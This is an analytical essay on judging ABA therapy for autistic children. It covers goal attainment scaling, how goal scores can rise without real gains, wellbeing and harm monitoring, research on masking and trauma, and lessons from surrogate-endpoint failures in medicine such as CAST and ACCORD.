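Suppose Sam scores +1 for asking for a break, +1 for toothbrushing, and 0 for each of the other two goals. With every weight set at 1, Σwx is 2, Σw² is 4 and (Σw)² is 16. The expression under the square root is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 16 = 7.6, and its square root is 2.757. T is therefore 50 + 20/2.757 = 57.3, a little better than expected.

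If the team had set every expected level one step easier, the same behaviour would have scored +2, +2, +1 and +1. Σwx would be 6 and T would be 71.8. If scores followed a bell curve, about one child in four would reach 57.3, but only about one in seventy would reach 71.8.

The team's choice of weights also affects T. If the team had weighted the goal of asking for a break three times as heavily as the other goals, T would have been 59.1. If it had instead given that extra weight to stopping when called, on which Sam scored 0, T would have been 54.6.

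Teams also differ in how they score no change. In *Balance and Coordination Improvements in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a child who stays at the starting level scores −2. *Individualized Remotely Supervised Motor Activity Programs Promote Rehabilitation Goal Achievement* scores that as −1 and keeps −2 for getting worse, which makes sense for its participants, who have Rett syndrome and may lose abilities. A child who stayed at the starting level on four equally weighted goals would get a T-score of 21.0 by the first method and 35.5 by the second.

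In Kiresuk and Sherman's design, someone other than the therapist would choose the goals, ideally without telling the therapist what they were. The centre would then assign patients to treatments at random, and a worker not involved in the treatment would score the results. Easy goals would raise scores in every group alike, so comparisons between treatments would stay fair. Kiresuk and Sherman warned against comparing T-scores over time within a programme, or between programmes that set goals differently.

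An ABA progress report lacks most of that protection. It follows one child over time, and the analyst who supervises the teaching also wrote the goals. *Goal Attainment Scaling in Patients With Burning Mouth Syndrome* notes that the average of 50 holds only if people set goals without bias. Bias can also lower scores. *Goal-Attainment Scaling as a Method for Evaluating Mental Health Programs* warns that over-optimism about therapy can undermine them and suggests checking them against outside measures.

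### Goals met and everyday skills in 154 children

One large outside check, *Concordance between patient-centered and adaptive behavior outcome measures after applied behavior analysis* (Choi, Lotfizadah and colleagues, 2022), comes from a health system in Southern California. The researchers randomly sampled 334 of 4,145 autistic children whose doctors had referred them for ABA, then analysed data from the 154 who stayed for 24 months and had complete data.

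Analysts and parents set goals together and reviewed them every six months. For each area of behaviour, the researchers calculated the share of active goals the child had met. They chose 50% as the threshold for meaningful progress because no accepted standard existed.

They compared this with the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, on which a parent or caregiver reports what a child does in communication, daily living and social life. The overall score is relative to other children of the same age, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The researchers counted a rise of two points in a year as meaningful.

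These correlations are between the share of goals met and the change on the Vineland over the preceding year. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

| Type of goal | At 12 months | At 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing unwanted behaviour | 0.07 | −0.19 |
| Understanding and using language | 0.16 | 0.06 |
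| Using language socially | Below 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Self-help and daily living | 0.07 | −0.14 |
| Caregivers' own learning and participation | −0.04 | −0.02 |

No type of goal had a statistically significant positive correlation with Vineland change. The result for self-help goals is especially surprising, because the Vineland covers daily living. The only significant correlation was the −0.19 for behaviour-reduction goals, which would mean that children who met more of them gained slightly less in everyday skills. That result deserves little weight on its own, because one significant correlation among ten could easily arise by chance, but the lack of any clear positive relationship is harder to dismiss.

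The measures also moved in opposite directions over time. In the second year, more children met at least half of their goals, with significant increases for both kinds of language goal, but fewer made a meaningful gain on the Vineland.

The average correlation between the four types of child goal was about 0.26 at 12 months, close to Kiresuk and Sherman's 0.3, but only about 0.07 at 24 months. Kiresuk and Sherman had expected success on one set of goals to imply similar success on another, though they left this to be tested in practice. That expectation hardly held for these children by the second year, so a single total could give little information about goals that nobody had set.

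Choi and colleagues offer several explanations. Analysts may have learned what each child could manage and set more achievable goals in the second year. The Vineland may have missed real progress, because its developers did not design it to measure treatment results. It also scores each child against other children, so a child can learn new skills and still lose points if others learn faster.

The two measures also relied on different people. Only parents answered the Vineland, and they may have understated progress for fear of losing the service. Analysts helped to judge the goals and may have wanted to show success. Finally, the children received little therapy. They averaged 9.5 hours a week, and only 28% received at least 80% of what their analysts had prescribed.

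In the second year, children met more of their goals but made smaller Vineland gains. Low doses and an insensitive scale could explain why the Vineland gains were small, but not why children met more goals. Easier goals would explain that rise. The fall in Vineland gains is more likely to have happened because progress slows with time and age, as the researchers also suggest. Nobody rated how difficult the goals were, so it's impossible to tell from the data how much each explanation contributed. An independent analyst could have narrowed this down by comparing a sample of first-year and second-year goals.

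A kinder interpretation is that families may have made progress towards goals that mattered to them but that the Vineland hardly measures. If Sam stops screaming at the toothbrush, everyone's evenings improve, but Sam's overall score may not change.

A companion paper, *Patient Outcomes After Applied Behavior Analysis for Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Choi, Bhakta and colleagues, 2022), reports uneven Vineland gains. Over two years, children with the lowest starting scores gained nine points on average, while those in the next band gained 0.1. Some of the nine points may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to rise when measured again. The paper also reports that 14% of the children who had left by 12 months, and so were missing from the comparison, left because they had met their goals. Those children might have shown a closer connection between goals and everyday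 skills.

Even a perfect correlation with the Vineland would not have shown that children were living better. The Vineland records whether a child gets dressed or talks to other people, but not whether the child is frightened or in pain while doing so. Quality-of-life questionnaires come closer to measuring how well a child is living, but the researchers had none in their data.

### Skills that stay in the therapy room

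A child can also meet a goal without gaining an everyday skill, if they use the new skill only where someone taught it. Researchers consider separately how closely a measure matches what the therapist taught and how closely the test situation resembles the therapy. *Understanding the Effects of Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions* (Crank, Sandbank and colleagues, 2021) uses pointing as an example. If a therapist teaches a child to point, the number of times the child points is a proximal outcome, while broader social communication is a distal one. If the same therapist counts the pointing during play with the same toys, the outcome is also context-bound. A generalised outcome is measured in a situation that differs from the therapy in several ways, such as a session with an unfamiliar examiner and different materials.

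*Project AIM* (Sandbank, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues, 2019) pooled 1,615 results from 130 groups of young autistic children. Effects were 0.17 standard deviations smaller for distal outcomes than for proximal ones, and there was weaker evidence that they were also smaller for generalised outcomes. The update, *Autism intervention meta-analysis of early childhood studies (Project AIM)* (Sandbank, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues, 2023), covered 252 studies and 13,304 children and strengthened both findings. Effects were 0.15 standard deviations smaller for distal outcomes and 0.27 smaller for generalised ones. The gap of 0.27 is substantial, given that naturalistic therapies improved social communication by 0.35 in randomised trials.

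Crank and colleagues found the same two gaps in a separate analysis of 27 studies of naturalistic therapies, even though the everyday settings of these therapies might be expected to help skills spread.

Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a few months of teaching will change scores on a broad test less than on a narrow one. The meta-analyses also compare different outcomes across many studies and do not follow a single skill from one setting to another. *Beyond intervention into daily life* says that following a skill this way requires at least two measures of the taught skill, one where the child learned it and another somewhere else.

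Skills often carry over to new situations to some extent. *Generalisation of Social Communication Skills by Autistic Children During Play-Based Assessments* cites a review in which eight of nine randomised trials found some generalisation. *From Self-Regulation to Function*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found an average benefit of 0.25 standard deviations on everyday outcomes that were not directly trained. It also cites an earlier finding that members of social-skills groups reported large gains, which came from knowing more about social behaviour rather than using it more. Teachers' reports showed no significant effect.

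Whether a skill needs to carry over to other settings depends on the goal. Sandbank and colleagues pointed out in their first meta-analysis that better engagement in class may be worth having even if it appears only there. Sam's toothbrushing only needs to work at one or two sinks, but Sam may need to ask for a break on a bus or in a hospital, with people who have never seen the tablet.

### How the number can rise while life stays the same

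Kiresuk and Sherman thought one great advantage of written goals was that anyone responsible for a programme could read them and object. Reviewers can do the same with the rest of the record, as long as they look beyond the final score. Five ways of raising that score leave signs they can look for.

| What happens | Why the number rises | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst sets easier goals | Sam starts closer to the finish | High scores before teaching begins, mastery within days, or T-scores averaging well above 50 across many children |
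| The analyst splits a goal into parts | One skill yields several successes | Many new goals from a single routine, with no rise in the number of routines Sam completes |
| The technician prompts without recording it | Sam's success includes the adult's help | Scores that drop when another technician takes over, or help on video that is missing from the data sheet |
| Sam succeeds only with one therapist | The average comes mostly from that therapist's sessions | Large differences between therapists, or no entries from home and school |
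| The analyst puts difficult goals on hold | Failures leave the calculation | A cluster of goals put on hold shortly before a report is due |

Splitting a goal into steps is often good teaching. Sam may need to learn the steps of brushing teeth one at a time, such as picking up the brush, putting paste on it and opening the mouth. But if the analyst lists eight steps as separate goals and Sam masters six, the report gains six successes even though Sam still can't brush without help. Recording the steps under one goal avoids this.

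Clinics are also hard to compare because analysts divide and word goals differently. Samelson (2023) argues in *Beyond Goal Attainment* that goal mastery can be very subjective unless providers use exactly the same curriculum. Samelson is the chief clinical officer of Catalight, a US care network that has an interest in this argument because it has developed its own wellbeing scales. Still, the example of toothbrushing's eight steps supports the argument.

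Prompting is especially hard to detect when the person who gives the therapy also assesses the child. In their first meta-analysis, Sandbank and colleagues described how a parent trained in an intervention becomes better at drawing communication out of a child. A later test with that parent can show improvement even if the child would communicate no more than before with anyone else. The parent's new skill is useful at home, but the child doesn't have that help at school.

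Putting goals on hold can change a result even if the observations stay the same. Suppose Sam has ten goals and has met four, which is 40%. If the analyst puts three of the unmet goals on hold, Sam has met four out of seven, or 57%. Choi and colleagues' calculation leaves out goals that are on hold or discontinued, so this change alone would take Sam past their 50% threshold.

The analyst may have had good reasons for the changes. Sam may have a painful new tooth, or the family may have asked for a rest from toothbrushing. A reviewer can judge that only if the record includes the original wording of every goal, the date of each change and the reason for it. If the database overwrites the old entries, the reviewer will see only seven goals and four successes.

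## Measuring wellbeing and recording harm

A reviewer with the full history of Sam's goals would still not know whether Sam sleeps well, likes the technician or dreads Tuesdays. A clinic has to find these things out separately, and asking works poorly with a five-year-old who has few words. The clinic also has to look for harm deliberately. Researchers who study early autism therapies have seldom done so, which is one reason people still disagree about how often the therapies cause harm.

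### What wellbeing could mean for someone who may not speak

The World Health Organization defines quality of life as a person's view of their own situation, given their culture, values and goals. Holmes and Miller (2020), in *Why it is critical to assess quality of life*, apply this definition to autistic people. The definition suits an adult who can describe how their life is going, but Sam may have no overall view of this, or no way to express one.

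Philosophers often group theories of wellbeing into three families, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A clinic would record different things under each.

| What makes a life go well | What a clinic would record for Sam | What the record could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling good more than bad | Smiles, crying, signs of pain, sleep | Tooth decay that doesn't hurt yet |
| Getting what one wants | Choices, refusals, and whether adults act on them | Wants that Sam has had no chance to form, such as wanting to swim |
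| Having goods such as health, friendship and some control over one's life | Dental checks, time with other children, decisions that adults leave to Sam | Whether Sam enjoys any of it |

These theories can lead to different conclusions about the same person's wellbeing. One participant in Holmes and Miller's research found full-time work stressful, and her mood improved dramatically when she switched to part-time work. The change would have counted as a loss on a checklist that included full-time employment as a good.

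Present wants and feelings treat toothbrushing differently as measures of wellbeing. If Sam pushes the brush away tonight, a clinic that went only by present wants would stop. A clinic that went by feelings would have to weigh two bad minutes every evening against a toothache next year, which nobody can observe yet.

A clinic can keep one or two records from each row without deciding which theory of wellbeing is right. Conflicting records are a reason to look more closely, for example if Sam smiles through every session but no longer picks anything when offered a choice.

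### Questionnaires for the person and the parent

Holmes and Miller adapted PROMIS, a set of health questionnaires for the general population, with advice from autistic people and their families. They chose 14 short questionnaires for children and teenagers and 19 for adults, on topics such as sleep, anxiety, isolation and life satisfaction. They deliberately left out milestones such as full-time work and independent living.

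The study included 856 autistic people aged 5 to 65, and parents answered for the children and some of the teenagers. Most participants said they could finish the questions in about 20 minutes. The team had to present the questions in the standard way to allow comparison with the general population. This excluded adults who needed intensive support to respond, and Sam may grow up to be one of them.

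For now, one of Sam's parents would have to answer a questionnaire. A common choice is the Child and Family Quality of Life questionnaire (CFQL-2), which Forta also used. Its seven scales cover the child, the family, the caregiver, money, social support, the caregiver's relationship with a partner, and coping. The child's scale accounts for at most 20 of the 130 points, so the total can rise because a parent has found a better job.

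Edwards and Wierzba (2026), in *Fully Virtual, Focused Applied Behavior Analysis Services*, compared the first and latest CFQL-2 scores of 298 families whose children received ABA by video. The total score rose for 40.9% of families and fell for 25.8%. On the child's scale, 34% rose and 22% fell. The study had no comparison group, and nobody has established how large a change must be to matter. The analyst who treated the child also interviewed the parent for the CFQL-2, so an unhappy parent had to tell that analyst directly. Wierzba works for the company that provided the therapy.

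The CFQL-2 is also part of a standard set of measures from ICHOM, the International Consortium for Health Outcomes Measurement. ICHOM's *Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2023) lists it alongside measures of everyday skills, leisure preferences, mood and sleep. The set also includes a scale of repetitive behaviour, the kind of outcome measure Ne'eman objects to. Most of the American members of the group that developed the set worked for organisations that provide therapy.

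Catalight, the care network where Samelson works, instead leaves IQ and the core symptoms of autism out of its outcome measures. Its *ASD & Outcomes* (2024) explains that these are only weakly related to wellbeing. The measures it uses include a 15-item wellbeing scale for parents or patients, a sleep questionnaire and a running record of behaviour dangerous enough to risk injury or police involvement.

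Parents' answers are better evidence about some matters than others. In a 2001 review of research on children's quality of life, Christine Eiser and Rachel Morse found that parents and children agreed more about visible things, such as physical functioning, than about emotions and social life. Masking might increase the disagreement about emotions and social life. In *Exploring the association between social camouflaging and self- versus caregiver-report discrepancies*, Lei, Leigh and colleagues (2024) suggest that teenagers may use it to hide anxiety and depression as well as autistic traits, which would affect how severe their caregivers think the symptoms are. Nobody can calculate agreement for a child who, like Sam, can't complete the form, so the size of the parent's error is unknown.

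### Watching for happiness and for refusal

Carolyn Green and Dennis Reid tried observation instead. In a 1996 study of people with profound multiple disabilities, they counted smiling, laughing, and yelling while smiling as signs of happiness, and frowning, grimacing, crying, and yelling without smiling as signs of unhappiness. They tested these definitions by comparing how people behaved when they had things they liked with how they behaved when they had things they disliked.

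Sam may show feelings in less conventional ways, such as flapping when delighted and going quiet when in pain. In 2012, Marsha Parsons, Reid and colleagues asked caregivers how particular autistic adults showed happiness, then checked the answers against what those adults chose to do. Sam's parents could draw up a similar list. An observer could then watch Sam for one minute at each of ten preset times and note whether Sam seemed happy, unhappy or neither.

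These checks show how Sam seems at particular moments. They can't show whether Sam is lonely, and a technician can get smiles during an unpleasant task by giving out enough stickers. Leaf and colleagues, the behaviour analysts who defended ABA in 2021, also want clinics and researchers to measure happiness, friendships and unwanted outcomes such as anxiety. They warn that many standard anxiety and trauma tests have no norms for autistic people.

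Recording assent also starts with a list of signs. Sam may agree by coming to the table or reaching for the materials, and refuse by turning away, going limp or heading for the door. Therapists may already class these signs of refusal as problem behaviour. Dawson and Fletcher-Watson (2021), in *When autism researchers disregard harms*, object that interventions treat almost anything autistic people show, including pain, fear and sadness, as noncompliant "problem" behaviour. A technician could record Sam pushing a worksheet away as withdrawn assent or as a behaviour to reduce. If the plan treats it only as a behaviour to reduce, and the plan succeeds, Sam will lose a clear way to refuse.

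The number of refusals means little without a record of how the adults responded. Suppose Sam refuses twelve times in one week and the adults pause eleven times. In another week Sam refuses twice, and nobody pauses. The second week may well be worse, because Sam may have learned that refusing doesn't work.

### How rarely researchers have looked for harm

Bottema-Beutel, Crowley and colleagues (2021), in *Adverse event reporting in intervention research for young autistic children*, examined 150 reports of group studies of non-drug interventions. They distinguished adverse events, meaning any physical or psychological distress to participants, from adverse effects, meaning those the intervention appears to have caused. Only 11 reports mentioned either. One recorded adverse events, and three others recorded adverse effects.

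The team found more signs of harm in the reasons given for children dropping out. Of the 54 studies that gave reasons, 10 reported reasons that qualified as adverse events and 8 reported reasons that qualified as adverse effects. Another 12 gave reasons too vague to classify.

Dawson and Fletcher-Watson add that none of the 150 reports mentioned any monitoring of adverse events. They acknowledge that a 2016 trial led by Fletcher-Watson was among those with evidence of harm that the researchers had not recognised. Reporting has improved little since. According to *Maximizing the Quality and Reporting Standards of Autism Intervention Science*, a later review of 289 reports found that 10% mentioned adverse events and only eight described how researchers had tracked them. *Intensive behavioural interventions based on applied behaviour analysis for young children*, which pooled data on individual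 children, found almost no information on adverse effects. Most of the studies it included measured outcomes only up to two years after recruitment.

Leaf and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no data linked any number of hours of ABA with harm, but hardly any studies had collected such data.

The 2025 trial report *Complex, low-intensity, individualised naturalistic developmental behavioural intervention in toddlers and pre-schoolers* records at least one adverse event in 54 of 68 children in the new programme (79%) and 44 of 66 who had the usual early intervention (67%). Without the comparison group, the 79% could wrongly suggest that the programme caused widespread harm. Infections made up about 45% of all events, as one might expect with small children. The researchers judged that the programme had certainly caused one injury and had possibly caused one infection and one case of aggressive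 behaviour.

A baseline matters for the same reason. In *Adverse event assessment in a parenting programme*, about 9% of families reported an adverse event before the programme had started, and 10% did so after the first session. If Sam's team began recording bad nights only after therapy had started, it could not tell how many were usual.

Even careful monitoring can miss a harm that the plan defines as success. Dawson and Fletcher-Watson point out that when an intervention aims to remove every sign of autism, therapists may count the loss of a child's interests as a benefit. They also mention the activities that therapy displaces. If Sam stops lining up trucks and gives up Thursday swimming for therapy, neither change would appear on a list of injuries.

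### Masking and mental health

Critics of goals that promote passing rely partly on research into masking. *Processes Associated with the Development of Depression in Autistic Individuals*, a 2025 review, found links between masking and poor mental health whether the autistic person, a clinician or a caregiver assessed the masking. In one study of autistic adults, both men and women who masked more reported more depression, general anxiety and social anxiety. *The association between autism, camouflaging and anxiety with suicidal ideation in women* (2026) connects masking with suicidal thoughts and finds that anxiety accounts for part of the link. *Does Camouflaging Cause Reduced Quality of Life?* cites research that also links masking with lower quality of life in non-autistic people.

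The association is fairly consistent, though its size varies between studies. It is much less certain what causes it. Masking is tiring and could make someone depressed, but an anxious person may also mask more for fear of rejection. Bullying could cause both the masking and the distress. *The Relationship Between Camouflaging and Lifetime Depression* notes that the earlier surveys recruited people online who said they were autistic, and measured their depression only once.

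Most participants in this research are also unlike Sam. The 2026 paper on women cites a review covering 4,808 autistic people, most of them white, female and diagnosed as adults. They could describe their own masking. A five-year-old whose therapist rewards them for keeping their hands still may be harmed in a similar way without intending to hide anything, but surveys of adults can't show this.

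*Outcomes of ABA intervention* (Michel and Eigsti, 2025), a small study presented as a conference poster, compared 59 people, mostly in their late teens and twenties, according to the treatments their parents remembered. Those who had received behavioural therapy scored higher on life satisfaction (25.75 against 19.56) and reported less masking (3.83 against 4.45), the opposite of what critics of ABA would expect. However, only 16 people had not received it. The researchers had deliberately recruited 29 people who no longer showed signs of autism, so the sample overrepresents an outcome that is uncommon among diagnosed children.

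### What people who had ABA report

For *Recalling hidden harms*, McGill and Robinson (2020) used interviews and an anonymous questionnaire to collect accounts from ten autistic adults who had received ABA as children. The accounts mainly described harm. For *Experiences of Autistic Individuals, Caregivers and Healthcare Providers with ABA-Derived Therapies*, Jonkman, den Hartog and colleagues (2025) held focus groups in the Netherlands. One autistic adult remembered a practitioner pulling a teddy bear out of their hands and keeping it until they did the task properly. A parent in another group was convinced that their son, who has a severe intellectual disability, would never have learned to speak without ABA.

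A clinic can learn from such accounts what to look out for, but ten people or one focus group can't show how common an experience is. Jonkman and colleagues ran a survey after their focus groups.

| | Autistic adults (33) | Parents of children under 16 (45) | Legal representatives of autistic adults (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction out of 10 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Reported at least one positive result | 72.7% | 86.7% | 82.1% |
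| Reported at least one negative result | 75.8% | 48.9% | 32.1% |

Most of the autistic adults reported both good and bad results. Their reports differed greatly from the parents', but the two groups were describing different people. The adults had received therapy about 21 years earlier on average, at age 16, and more than half had an above-average IQ. The parents' children had received it about three and a half years earlier, at about age six, and over a third had an intellectual disability. Therapy may have improved in the meantime, or the children may become more critical when they grow up.

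The most disputed figures come from Kupferstein's (2018) *Evidence of increased PTSD symptoms in autistics exposed to applied behavior analysis*, an online survey of 243 autistic adults and 217 caregivers. Of those exposed to ABA, 46% met the survey's threshold for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting reaction to frightening or overwhelming events. They were 86% more likely to meet it than those who had not been exposed.

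Leaf, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Kupferstein's claims of the relationship of behavioral intervention to PTSS*, criticised Kupferstein's survey for leading questions, lack of validation, unconfirmed diagnoses and incomplete descriptions of the therapies. Chown, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Leaf et al.'s critique of Kupferstein's finding*, conceded that the survey had methodological problems, but pointed out that Kupferstein had worked alone and unfunded, while the critics had funding from a behaviour analysts' interest group and an anonymous supporter of ABA. They asked for independent researchers to repeat the work.

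The criticism of the method is sound regardless of who paid for it. Some participants were recruited through social media and support groups, although *Ins and Outs of Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA) Intervention* notes that at least half came through a research registry. The adults were diagnosed with autism at an average age of 25. Those who had ABA as children had probably been diagnosed much earlier, so they may have differed from the other adults before any therapy began. *Autistic traits in childhood and post-traumatic stress disorder as young adults*, which followed children as they grew up, found that those with more autistic traits were more likely to have had PTSD by early adulthood. If children with more obvious traits are also more likely to be sent for ABA, the two groups would differ in PTSD even if ABA had no effect.

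Kupferstein's 46% is less striking when compared with a baseline. According to *Autism, Obesity, and PTSD Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, over 40% of autistic people report PTSD symptoms within the past month. That baseline doesn't explain the difference between the exposed and unexposed groups, though. Kupferstein also predicted that nearly half of children would meet the criteria for PTSD four weeks after starting ABA. Chown and colleagues thought this followed from the findings, but a survey taken at one point in time can't show when symptoms began.

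Self-selection can produce figures like these by itself. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people who had ABA have PTSD. If 30% of those 200 answer a survey about ABA and trauma, but only 10% of the other 800 do, the survey gets 60 respondents with PTSD and 80 without. The apparent rate is 43%, when the true rate is 20%. Self-selection can also make the apparent rate too low. If only 5% of the people with PTSD answer, because they would rather not think about it, the apparent rate is 11%. Jonkman and colleagues found people with good experiences easier to recruit and suspected this kind of avoidance.

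### What insurance records add

Records that don't depend on anyone volunteering avoid that problem. Aguirre Mtanous, Koenig and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Outcomes Associated with Applied Behavior Analysis*, used private insurance claims to compare 17,120 autistic people under 18 who had received ABA with the same number who had no record of it. The ABA group had 30% higher odds of being admitted to hospital for mental health reasons and a 32% higher rate of such admissions. Within the ABA group, the researchers found no relationship between the amount of therapy and PTSD, suicidality or length of hospital stay.

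This is the largest study of the question so far, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference in admissions. But doctors may refer children to ABA because of the same crises that put them in hospital. Suppose ABA has no effect, and that 5% of children with severe self-injury and 1% of other children go into hospital each year. If 20% of the ABA group and 10% of the comparison group have severe self-injury, the admission rates will be 1.8% and 1.4%. The odds of admission are then 29% higher in the ABA group, almost exactly what the study found.

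The researchers matched the two groups, which reduces such differences only to the extent that the insurance claims record them. Claims list diagnoses and treatments, but usually not how often a child bangs their head. The result is a good reason to investigate further, but it can't establish whether ABA caused the admissions or rule out harm that never leads to a hospital stay.

Leaf and colleagues have suggested a better study. Providers would recruit many former clients, and evaluators who were not behaviour analysts and did not know the study's purpose would assess them. Recruiting through providers could miss families who left angry, since they may be hard to trace or unwilling to take part. Combining the study with insurance records would help show who was missing.

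### A weekly record for Sam

Sam's team needs to act before that study is done. The following records would take about half an hour a week, divided among several people. The times are estimates.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minutes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep, illness, signs of pain and changes in medicine | Parent, each morning | 4 |
| Ten one-minute checks for Sam's signs of happiness and unhappiness, at least four of them outside therapy | A second staff member in therapy; a parent or teacher elsewhere | 10 |
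| Every refusal or attempt to leave, and what the adult did | Technician | 5 |
| Picture cards of the week's activities, which Sam sorts into ones to keep and ones to avoid | Parent or teacher | 5 |
| A short phone call about anything unusual, and anything Sam has stopped doing | Someone who does not work on Sam's plan, with the parent | 5 |

For the phone call, the clinic could borrow from two trials. *Intensive Interaction for children and young people*, a trial for pupils with profound disabilities, plans to record distress that is out of character, reduced communication, worse sleep and new or worsening behaviour. *Using music to assist language learning in autistic children* has a separate category for distress beyond a child's usual behaviour, and relies on parents to know what is usual. The caller should also ask about trucks and swimming, because a parent may not think of a lost pastime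 as harm. Every six months, the caller could also go through the CFQL-2 with the parent, so that the parent doesn't have to give the answers to Sam's analyst.

The team should start these records about four weeks before teaching a new goal, and should not draw strong conclusions from a single week. If Sam is happy half the time, ten checks will find between three and seven happy moments in 89% of weeks, so a fall from five to three is weak evidence of a change. A fall in the four-week total from 20 to 12 out of 40 is stronger evidence, because a total of 12 or fewer would come up less than 1% of the time if nothing had changed.

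If the software maximised the total of these records instead of goals mastered, each record could still go wrong as a target. Software that chose when to do the checks could raise Sam's recorded happiness from five out of ten to eight by doing them during music lessons. It could reduce refusals by never offering anything difficult, but then Sam would not learn to ask for a break or tolerate a toothbrush. Staff under pressure might stop recording the times Sam turns away. A clinic could raise the CFQL-2 total by helping parents with money and childcare, which is worth doing but may change little for Sam.

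The records are more trustworthy if nobody gains from making them look better. The clinic could keep at least the phone call and the checks outside therapy as held-out measures, which the software neither sees nor earns points for. People can also distort the records. Dawson and Fletcher-Watson expect conflicts of interest to undermine attempts to track harm through routine data, and a clinic whose funding depended on Sam's happiness score would have such a conflict. Keeping the five records separate makes distortion easier to notice, because a technician who stops writing down refusals can't also change how Sam sorts the cards at home.

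## Testing whether goal attainment stands for wellbeing

If Sam's clinic kept the weekly wellbeing record for every child, it could eventually check whether children who master more goals also sleep better and seem happier. Medical researchers have spent decades on similar checks. Many of their trials use a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as a laboratory value that is used in place of measuring how patients feel, function or survive. A trial can show within weeks that a drug changes a blood test, but it may take ten years to show that the drug prevents strokes. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews in which over half of US and European drug approvals relied on surrogates.

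Some surrogates have predicted well what happened to patients. Others were correlated with survival and still led doctors to prescribe drugs that killed people.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats are a risk factor for death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. It seemed safe to reason that if extra beats can set off a fatal rhythm, a drug that removes them should save lives. But early safety data had already linked one of the drugs, flecainide, to new rhythm disturbances, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

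The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a full trial in June 1987, after an encouraging pilot study. Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* reports that doctors took the unusual step of giving patients the drugs openly before random assignment, to find out whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Only those patients went on to receive a drug or a placebo. Drug treatment had therefore already improved the surrogate, the rate of extra beats, in everyone who took encainide or flecainide in the main trial.

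The institute stopped both drugs in April 1989. Patients had been in the trial for ten months on average.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so a doctor following a few patients would have had little warning. The researchers could not explain how the drugs killed people. A follow-on trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early because of excess deaths.

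Extra heartbeats were a sign of danger in untreated patients, but suppressing them with these drugs did not remove the danger. Similarly, a child who masters few goals may well be struggling, but a programme could raise the number mastered without relieving whatever was wrong.

### Blood sugar and kidney function

A surrogate can also work with one treatment and fail with another. In the ACCORD trial, doctors treated over 10,000 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Their surrogate was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. The intensive treatment group aimed for less than 6%, and the other group aimed for 7.0% to 7.9%. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* recounts that the researchers stopped the intensive treatment early because 257 people in that group had died, compared with 203 in the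 other.

*Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with a similar trial, ADVANCE. Intensive treatment lowered HbA1c to 6.4% in both trials, though in different ways, and only ACCORD had excess deaths. Severe low blood sugar affected 16.2% of the intensive group in ACCORD and 2.7% in ADVANCE. Low blood sugar may have contributed to the deaths, though *Search for the glycated hemoglobin target minimizing mortality*, from October 2026, still describes the cause as unsettled. The ACCORD patients also started with higher blood sugar.

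Kidney researchers have had more success with how quickly the glomerular filtration rate (GFR) falls. GFR is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression* (Odler and Fu, 2024) describes an analysis of 186,312 people in 66 randomised trials of 17 treatments. Treatments that slowed the fall in GFR more also prevented more kidney failure, and the correlation was nearly perfect.

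The main reason is that kidney failure is the loss of this filtering ability, so a patient can't reach it without a fall in GFR, whereas a heart patient can die of many things besides extra beats. Taylor and colleagues report that treatments that left the decline in GFR unchanged also made little difference to kidney failure. But part of this agreement comes from the definitions, because the researchers counted a very low GFR as kidney failure, along with dialysis and transplants. Measuring GFR also wouldn't detect liver damage that a drug could cause while protecting the kidneys.

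### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a good surrogate: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods, explains how Prentice turned this definition into criteria. The surrogate must predict the real outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome.

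For a therapy programme, the second requirement can be written as:

P(W | G, T) = P(W | G)

Here W is wellbeing, G is the number of goals mastered and T is the programme the child received. The equation means that if we know how many goals a child has mastered, also knowing the programme doesn't help us predict the child's wellbeing. If the equation holds, two children who have each mastered six goals, one through play and the other through long drills, should be equally likely to be doing well. It fails if a programme benefits or harms children in ways that don't depend on the number of goals they master.

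This test is very demanding and hard to carry out. A trial with too few children may miss a real difference between the two groups. The comparison can also mislead if something nobody measured, such as chronic pain, affects both goal attainment and wellbeing. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) conclude that the criteria remain important as ideas but have not produced convincing claims that a surrogate works.

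Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation*, tried several versions of the criteria on a trial of solanezumab, an Alzheimer's drug that had shown no benefit. They estimated how much of the drug's effect on thinking and memory passed through amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain. The estimates were all close to zero, but some confidence intervals were up to 17 times as wide as others, depending on choices that all seemed reasonable. A clinic that ran one such analysis on its own records could easily be overconfident in the result.

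### Comparing effects across trials

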